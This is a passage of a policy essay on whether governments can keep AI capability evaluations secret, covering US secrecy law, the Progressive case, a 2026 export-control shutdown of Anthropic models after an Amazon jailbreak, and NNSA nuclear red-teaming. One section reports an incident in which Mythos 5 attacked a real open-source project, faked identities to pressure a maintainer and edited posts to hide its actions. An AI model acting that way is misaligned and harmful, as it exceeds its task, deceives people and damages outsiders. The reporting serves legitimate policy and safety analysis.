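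Budgets explain less of the difference in findings than one might expect. A full 100-million-token attempt on the British range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts with either model cost less than $1,000. Building a realistic range and giving an agent working tools take far more expertise than running the attempts. If the tools are faulty, a team may blame the model for failures the tools caused.

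Results can also change with the version of a model. UK AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, and warned that later versions of the same model can change its estimates considerably. An evaluator who tests a hosted model a month later may be unable to access the old version. Downloaded weights stay the same, but companies that serve them may limit how much text the model can read at once. The Network therefore advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores before relying on their copy.

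A model may have seen a public benchmark in training, and it can also cheat during the test. If one team leaves internet access on and another turns it off, the first may record a high score because the model looked up the solutions.

### Which layers can outsiders reproduce?

An evaluation's main finding is the easiest to reproduce. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it, and UK AISI agreed. Irregular gave K3 the same ranking as the governments had, without using their private test items, so keeping such items secret does little to hide the conclusion.

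Scores are harder to match. ExploitBench is public, so a competent team with K3's weights should come within several points of 32%. An ordinary customer in Singapore or Shanghai would probably measure less than the American average of 76.2%, because the institutes obtained that figure with safeguards off. So secrecy could hide the exact abilities of American hosted models much better than those of Chinese open-weight ones.

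Evaluators don't need special access to find that a model's safeguards are weak. Anyone could ask K3 for an exploit and see that it tried to write one. Finding a rare jailbreak in a well-defended model takes more skill and luck, and two good teams may find different ones. A foreign team can also reach the same finding about dangerous output by having the model write a different exploit.

These results come mainly from hacking, maths and ordinary safety questions. Neither the Network's three exercises nor the K3 assessment tested help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, areas where a foreign team may lack the specialists to recognize a correct answer.

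## Which findings can a state legally keep secret?

Evaluators abroad can often reproduce an American agency's main result, but a law might still prohibit them from publishing it. American officials can keep a finding secret with four main legal tools: classification by executive order, the Atomic Energy Act's rules on nuclear information, export control, and promises made in contracts and security clearances. With small exceptions, only the nuclear rules let the government stop a private person from publishing something she worked out on her own.

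### Classification by executive order

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, and an authorized official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The categories include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. An agency could therefore easily classify its own test of a model's hacking ability, including the headline result and the exploits the model wrote.

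Under the US executive order on classification, officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. A score that only showed an American company behind a rival should therefore stay unclassified. Outsiders can't easily enforce these limits, because they don't know what officials have classified and the order gives them no right to sue.

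An earlier White House order, which Obama revoked, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. Obama's order does not define the term, but the old definition still explains why the rule leaves most outside evaluators free. An agency cannot regulate access to a test that someone else paid for and ran.

Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. An agency could collect published scores for 20 models, notice that every model fails against the same kind of attack, and classify the resulting table. A think tank could still build the same table from the same scores and publish it.

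Classified information stays classified until an authorized official changes its status, even after a leak. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a score that matches a secret American one, an American official is still not allowed to confirm the match. Classification lasts ten years by default, and officials can extend it to 25. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after two months, so an evaluation could easily remain classified long after people have lost interest in the model.

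The US Espionage Act of 1917 can apply to people, including foreigners, who obtain or publish secret defence documents without permission. Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose such documents, which had been leaked from inside the American government. A foreign laboratory that tests a model on its own is in a different position, because it takes nothing from the government.

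### Nuclear information that is "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a category of secret information called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the government decides from time to time which parts people can publish without undue risk, and the rest stays secret.

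The criminal penalties in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* (1954) apply to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". A person who passes it on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A lesser offence covers people who merely have reason to believe that disclosure would do either.

The Energy Department applies the law more narrowly than its wording might allow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department's classification director decides whether to classify it. The director must consider whether the information is already so widely known that secrecy would look absurd, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt. The department presumes that basic physics and chemistry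 are unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are restricted. If someone in the United States produced the information privately, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing and announce the decision without revealing what it concerns.

An American professor who got a commercial model to write out an accurate warhead design might hold Restricted Data, even if neither she nor the developer had ever seen a government document. Congress did not have language models in mind, but "all data" is broad enough to include their output. It would be much safer for her to publish only the finding that the model answers questions about warheads, because readers would learn nothing from it about building one. No similar statute covers biology, chemistry or hacking, so the broadest secrecy rule in American law does not apply to cyber capabilities,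 for which Trump ordered classified testing in June 2026.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to sue *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article, and the editors sent a copy to the Energy Department on February 27 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the magazine refused.

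On March 26 federal judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing those parts. American courts presume that orders stopping publication in advance, called prior restraints, are unconstitutional. Warren (1979) wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that he knew of no earlier American case of this kind.

Morland and the magazine argued that he had used only information available to any diligent reader. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that the design concepts in the article were not in the public literature. Experts for the defence, quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, replied that the basic secret took up eleven lines and that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, might well work it out from public sources.

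Warren thought Morland had added something by choosing the right facts and putting them together. He pointed out that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which other readers could not have done. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but he believed it could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct the mistake, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

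The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because those documents were historical, but mainly because Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data. But he also wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without that law. A government lawyer could quote that passage in a case about an AI model and a pathogen, where no such law exists.

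In June, Warren refused to lift the injunction, although the defence had found two government reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and they had been on the shelves for several years. Both sides agreed that one report contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he dismissed recent newspaper accounts as too vague and speculative to matter.

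The injunction against the magazine, its editors and Morland did not cover Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who described the design in a letter of his own. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped the case. Some government experts suspected that both Morland and Hansen had received inside help, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time. In November The Progressive printed Morland's article unchanged. Its editors wrote that the government's attempt to suppress the article had led to the disclosure of far more technical information than the article contained.

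No higher court ruled on the injunction, so we still don't know whether the government may treat information as born secret when a private person has worked it out from public sources. Warren's decision shows that a judge may grant such an order, but it does not bind other courts.

The decision would also be hard to extend to most AI findings. Warren blocked publication of only the technical passages, and he saw no reason the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. That reasoning might support an order against printing a working exploit, but hardly one against reporting that a model can write exploits. He also relied on his finding that nobody had published the key concept before, which a judge could not easily say of an answer that any customer can get from a model for a few dollars.

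### Export control

The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain technology and software to other countries and to foreign nationals. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Published* exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has made freely available, for example by posting them on a public website. The exceptions are some encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

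A second exclusion protects fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the conditions in *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Researchers must be free to publish and intend to do so. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets, but if the researchers accept broader limits on publication, they lose the exclusion until those limits end. An academic who lets a developer veto her paper could therefore lose a protection she would have had as an ordinary customer.

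These rules can work against careful researchers, because they restrict telling one trusted foreigner about a finding more than publishing it to everyone. Suppose a professor in Boston finds a dangerous technique, decides not to publish it and emails it to a colleague at UK AISI. Keeping it private may bring it under export control, and if the technique is on a control list, the email may require a licence. She could have posted the same technique on her website without one. In practice, many unpublished results can be sent to Britain without a licence.

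The separate rules on arms exports similarly exclude information in the public domain, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), university work loses its exclusion as fundamental research if the researchers accept limits on publication, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on access to the results.

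### Contracts and clearances

A state can most reliably keep a tester quiet by getting a promise of secrecy before the test. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), Frank Snepp, a former CIA employee, had agreed to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review, but he published a book without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the U.S. Supreme Court still awarded it the proceeds, which included about $60,000 in advances by the time of the suit. A review agreement can therefore restrict much more than classified information.

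Under Obama's order, employees, contractors and recipients of federal grants who disclose classified information can lose their jobs or their access to secrets, in addition to any criminal penalty. A contractor who produces something he believes should be secret has to protect it at once and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. So a company that builds a test for the government could have to keep a result secret before anyone has classified it.

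An agreement with a developer may also require agency staff to keep findings secret. Trump's order on AI testing calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms when companies give the government early access to a model. Unlike classification, these terms can bind a foreign institute that signs them, but an institute that refuses can still buy access to the model after its release.

### One finding, five evaluators

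Suppose an American agency tests a hosted model sold in most countries. The model writes working exploits for 30 of 40 types of pump controller that water companies use, and the agency classifies the result as Secret. Five other evaluators then test the model, and each reaches the same conclusion.

The first is a CAISSI employee with a clearance who has worked on the agency's test. She may not disclose any part of the finding, or confirm it if someone else publishes it. Even if the result were unclassified, her superiors could decline to publish it.

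The second, a cleared contractor, is in much the same position for work he does for the government. His company could run another test with its own money and for its own purposes, but it would have to show that it had not used the secret test items and that it had not chosen pump controllers because of what its staff learned on the government project.

The third is an American professor with no clearance, no relevant federal grant and an ordinary customer account. She may publish the headline result, the score and her own test items. If she also planned to publish the exploits, the government could ask a court to stop her. It would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act and would have to prove grave and immediate harm. Publishing working exploits for water pumps might meet that test, but publishing a score of 30 out of 40 almost certainly would not.

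The fourth is UK AISI. American classification does not restrict its own findings, though its agreement with the developer may. British ministers would decide whether to publish them, and might well decline in order to preserve good relations with Washington. American officials might also try to keep new models from the institute. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear whether the government's unpublished testing framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

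The last is a Chinese laboratory that accessed the model through an account abroad. The developer can close the account for breaking its terms of service but cannot withdraw the laboratory's paper.

| Evaluator | Classification order | Restricted Data rules, if the finding were nuclear | Export control | Contract or clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI employee | Applies | Apply | Applies to unpublished technology | Applies |
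| Cleared contractor | Applies to government work | Apply | Applies to unpublished technology | Applies |
| American professor | Does not apply | Apply, though the constitutional question is open | Mostly ends on publication | Only what she has signed |
| UK AISI | Does not apply to its own results | Doubtful | Only for controlled American technology | Only what it has signed |
| Chinese laboratory | Does not apply | Doubtful, and unenforceable in practice | Only for controlled American technology | Terms of service, which are hard to enforce |

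The entries on nuclear information abroad are doubtful because the criminal provision applies to "whoever" has the data and doesn't mention nationality, while the Energy Department's procedure for classifying privately produced information refers to people in the United States.

### British and Chinese secrecy laws

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 applies mainly to civil servants, the intelligence services and government contractors. UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so they could commit an offence by making a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations, or by releasing information likely to lead to a crime, which might include a working exploit. The Act can apply to a journalist who knowingly publishes a damaging leak, but not to a university team that gets the same exploit from the model itself.

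The National Security Act 2023 applies to anyone, anywhere in the world, who obtains or discloses protected information. But prosecutors must show both a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the person knew, or should have known, was harmful to Britain. A Chinese state laboratory would have such a link, but it would be hard to argue that the results of its own test on an American model were information that Britain protects.

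China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose revised version took effect in May 2024, requires all citizens and organizations to protect state secrets, which can include scientific and technological matters. Government bodies must also protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if released. Private Chinese evaluators therefore have much less protection from their government than American professors have from theirs. If officials in Beijing decided that a finding was a state secret, they could probably silence Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory within a day, but not a university in California.

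### Delay, detail and confirmation

Temporary or partial secrecy can still be useful. Warren argued that time can matter even if other countries will eventually learn a secret, and his orders held back Morland's article for about six months. A government can keep a finding secret most easily before a hosted model's release, when nearly everyone with access works for the developer or has signed an agreement. The developer can use that time to strengthen its filters, and water companies could use it to repair their pumps. After release, the delay may be much shorter. A Spanish team had tested DeepSeek-R1 and written up the results within eleven days of its release.

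An agency can also keep the details of a finding secret for much longer than the main result. In the water example, a foreign team could show that the model writes exploits for pumps without learning which 40 controllers the agency had tested or which ten had resisted. That list would help an attacker more than the score would, so the agency has a good reason to keep it secret even after others have published the main result.

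Official silence is most useful when outsiders cannot check an answer themselves. The U.S. Energy Department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that published information is secret or technically accurate. A foreign team that gets a description of a warhead from a model may therefore never learn whether the description is accurate.

The same silence can leave false alarms uncorrected. If a foreign laboratory announced that an American model had designed a workable warhead when the design was nonsense, the experts best able to refute the claim would have to say nothing. Legal action can also confirm the secret it is meant to protect. The government's suit against *The Progressive* showed foreign weapons programmes that Morland's description was largely correct.

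## Can a state stop foreign testing by cutting off access?

American secrecy law barely restricts an evaluator abroad who tests a model on her own. But a government could order the developer of a hosted model to stop serving foreigners. The US government first did this in June 2026, when it barred every foreign national from two new Anthropic models for 18 days. Officials said they feared hackers would misuse the models. The order also applied to foreign testers, though officials do not seem to have intended to stop foreign testing.

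### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the growth of this scheme, Project Glasswing, damaged trust between Anthropic and American security officials. The government approved a list of 111 further organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Even before the June release, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls.

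On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block hacking requests. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

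By Thursday, June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. The same day, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

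Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

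American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, without a deal. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide the next day.

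In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier succeeds against Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's verdict does little to explain why the government had to shut the model down.

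### How dangerous was Amazon's finding?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials called the controls a last resort. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the few flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than the capabilities the filters were meant to block. Anthropic had been saying since April that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and someone had now bypassed the safeguards meant to make one safe.

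Anthropic replied that the technique had not given access to those abilities. It repeated the work with less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the single exploit demonstration. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard now in use has some weakness.

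Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could check it because the other models stayed on sale. About 100 security professionals, from companies such as Nvidia and Google, signed an open letter making a similar point. The government published nothing comparable, and Anthropic complained that even the directive gave no specifics. On the available evidence, the reported output was no more dangerous than what customers could already get elsewhere. That evidence does not rule out that someone could have extended the technique to something worse, which would worry a cautious official dealing with a model this capable.

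Suspicion about motives made the dispute harder to judge. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the directive as further punishment. Sacks denied this. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was.

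### How soon did the finding become public?

The directive restricted access to the models but did not forbid anyone from discussing the flaw. On the night of June 12, Anthropic disclosed that the government was acting on a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 and outlined the technique. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) shows that the press had named Amazon as the source by 1:38 p.m. the next day, about 20 hours after the directive arrived. Kahn reported that a detailed technical account by an outside expert was public by June 15.

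The government's action probably sped this up. Amazon had first reported the flaw privately to a developer, as is usual, and the report might otherwise have stayed private for weeks. After hundreds of millions of people lost a product overnight, journalists and security researchers wanted to know why.

The shutdown did contain the technique in a different way, because nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 while the model was offline, however widely the press described the method. Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak by the time the model came back. A temporary withdrawal can therefore give a developer time for repairs, but any withdrawal would have done that, including one Anthropic arranged itself. A rule against foreign users added nothing to the repair, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

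### Can an export rule cover the use of a model?

The directive took the form of an "is-informed" letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can use such a letter to require a particular company to get a licence for a particular item, without first writing a general rule. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls against one specific frontier model.

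It is unclear what Anthropic had exported, because when a customer in London uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's servers and only questions and answers cross the border. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on the transfer of technology to its mere use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the department had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The two reporters also ask whether the order could survive First Amendment scrutiny, since earlier court decisions treated published computer code as protected speech.

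In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. That category is broad, and a court might well defer to the government on security. Anthropic complied while objecting, and the controls ended within three weeks, so the legal question is still open. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research would not help a foreign evaluator much, because they protect the paper she writes but do not require anyone to let her use the model.

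### What happened to British and European testers?

British testers already knew a good deal about Fable 5. Anthropic said that UK AISI was among the groups that had spent a combined thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. UK AISI had also reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack. UK AISI had therefore supplied some of the public evidence for the bar that American officials were now defending.

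The directive could not erase that knowledge, but it prevented further British tests. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the shutdown asking the White House to restore British access. Washington answered that there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in early June, and officials were still negotiating terms for secure access, Agence Europe reported. The offer ended days later, before ENISA had begun using the model. On September 10, an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

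The export controls lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited about three months. The unfinished terms may explain part of the difference. American influence may also explain some of it, because after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. The government had already shut a product down in one evening, so it may not need another directive to get its way.

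UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, with the developer's cyber filters off. The task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute compared seven models in 122 runs and gave them internet access to download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes ten runs in which models acted against real people or organizations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

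In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's staff noticed the behaviour only on July 28, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They stopped the runs within about an hour.

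In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but the model sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. The institute published a deeper analysis on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

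These findings concern how a model behaves, not how well it can hack or how well its filters work. An ordinary customer could not easily have reproduced them, because Mythos 5 was not on general sale and the institute had tested it in a configuration that nobody could buy. Anthropic cooperated and published a parallel study the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions.

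By then the institute's position had weakened. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, and the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing beforehand, although comparable American organizations had. According to the FT's account, summarized in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this had not happened before with a major model, and British officials feared American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. ENISA did not have version 5.1 either.

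| Tester | Before the June launch | After the controls ended | Mythos 5.1 before its launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Tested Fable 5's safeguards | Promised expanded early access to future models | Comparable American organizations had it |
| UK AISI | Tested Fable 5's safeguards | Tested Mythos 5 in July with cyber filters off | Reportedly left out |
| ENISA | Had an offer of Mythos, with terms unsettled | Testing Mythos 5 by September 10 | No access, even after launch |

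Anthropic did not explain the decision. No public evidence shows that it was a response to the incident report four weeks earlier, and the joint publication in October counts against a complete break. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a British government spokesperson, who said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. One missed model is weak evidence of a policy, but it shows that an institute without legal powers can lose access even if no government orders it.

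### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic ended all use of Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving the directive. No government could do the same to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, because people in many countries keep their own copies. The Chinese government could stop a company from releasing its next model, but it could not recall models already released, just as the US government could not recall OpenAI's gpt-oss.

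A British evaluator who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could still test Chinese models the next morning. One of them, Kimi K2.7, was among the models that reproduced the flaws in Amazon's report, so she could have used it to check Anthropic's side of the dispute. Denying access therefore changes which models foreigners can study more than how much they study. It may also affect which models they use. RUSI warns that unreliable access will push governments towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Washington would have little say over who tested it.

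Access controls on hosted models also fail to keep out all foreign testers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, has tested American models that their developers do not offer in mainland China. A ban that cut off only foreign users would probably have missed some of them. The June directive stopped all foreign access because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans and so cut off both.

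### Delay and its price

The directive did almost nothing to keep Amazon's finding secret. Fable 5 has been open to foreign customers since July 1, and any of them can look for jailbreaks or measure what the model does with its filters on. The later exclusions may have mattered more, because foreign institutes that cannot get a restricted model like Mythos 5.1 before launch, or with its filters off, are less likely to discover how it behaves. Denying this kind of access works fairly well at preventing findings that depend on it, especially before release.

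The US government also strengthened its own position. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Limiting a release in advance is much less disruptive than recalling a product, and foreign evaluators have little reason to object because they don't lose access they already had.

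Safety is a decent reason to keep deep access rare. In its July test, UK AISI put an unfiltered model on the open internet without live monitoring, and people outside the test had to deal with the result. The institute has since said it will tighten its network controls and watch runs as they happen. But a tester's nationality does not reliably show how careful it is. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its own models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

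The cutoff harmed defenders most immediately. ENISA wanted to use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses, and European organizations had to wait while attackers kept using whatever models they already had. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread, a gain that depends on reliable access. American companies also lost the models, and the first to regain Mythos 5 went without it for two weeks.

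Mistakes also become harder to catch. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If the American centre had run the July test, it might have found the same behaviour and told Anthropic, but given its record on American models, the US government would probably not have told the public. That information could be somewhat useful to the owner of an open-source project who receives a suspicious contribution from a stranger, because it shows that an AI agent has already tried this.

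## What can classified nuclear testing protect?

Foreign testers with access to a model can usually judge its answers, but not on nuclear weapons design, where the correct answers are secret. A government may therefore be able to keep a nuclear finding secret even when any foreign university can ask the same model the same questions. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested commercial models on this subject since 2024.

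### Why can't outsiders grade the answers?

OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions for the company, 222 on nuclear engineering and 87 that required more specialized knowledge. The highest-scoring OpenAI model, deep research, got 77% of the first set right and 74% of the second. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* says OpenAI used no classified information and so could not assess some steps in developing a nuclear weapon. The company believed GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but said a full evaluation would need the Energy Department.

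An outsider has few ways to check an answer that goes beyond the public literature. Calculations can expose some errors, but they may not show whether a detailed design would work, and she cannot build one to find out. Comparing answers from several models does not solve the problem, because the models may all have learned the same mistake from the same public sources. Americans with access to Restricted Data, the nuclear information that US law treats as secret from the start, are not allowed to tell her whether the answer is accurate.

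Their silence has a practical purpose, because scores can reveal the answers. If an agency gave a test of 20 questions with four options each and reported only the total number right, someone who knew the questions could change one answer at a time and resubmit. If the total rose, the new answer would be right, and if it fell, the old one would be. If it stayed the same, both would be wrong, and one more change would decide between the remaining two options. They would have the complete answer key after at most 41 submissions. No agency would allow that many, but a developer that knew the questions and got a score for each new version of its model could learn some of the answers in the same way.

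Publishing even the overall result of a test can be hazardous. If officials announced that a model gives accurate advice on warheads, its users would know they could trust that advice. A similar announcement about hacking would help criminals much less, because they can test exploits themselves. Publishing only reassuring results could also give information away, because people would notice when NNSA said nothing about a model and might infer that the model gives useful advice.

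Other nuclear questions can be tested without classified answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 policy scenarios and recorded which options they chose. About half the scenarios were on escalation, and the rest were on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The choices differed between models, and how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which state it was advising. A foreign team could repeat this work without a security clearance.

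| Subject of the test | Who can judge the answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy and crises | International relations experts | Jensen and colleagues' 151 scenarios |
| Unclassified nuclear engineering | University specialists | OpenAI's two question sets |
| Secret aspects of weapons design | Cleared experts in nuclear-armed states | NNSA's tests of Claude |

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

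NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Experts tried to make the model do what it should not, to check whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The tests needed a secure setting because the questions can be as sensitive as the answers. An expert who asks about a particular design choice reveals that the choice matters, and on Anthropic's ordinary service the question would have reached the company's servers.

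The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found. It told Axios it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of red teaming, the two sides began to build a safeguard. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed NNSA to share it with Anthropic's team, who could then use it without seeing the secrets behind it. NNSA thus passed on something useful it had learned but kept all four layers of its capability finding from the public, so outsiders still don't know whether Claude 3 Sonnet gave the experts anything dangerous.

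### How well does the classifier work?

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The classifier was hard to test because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' chats. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

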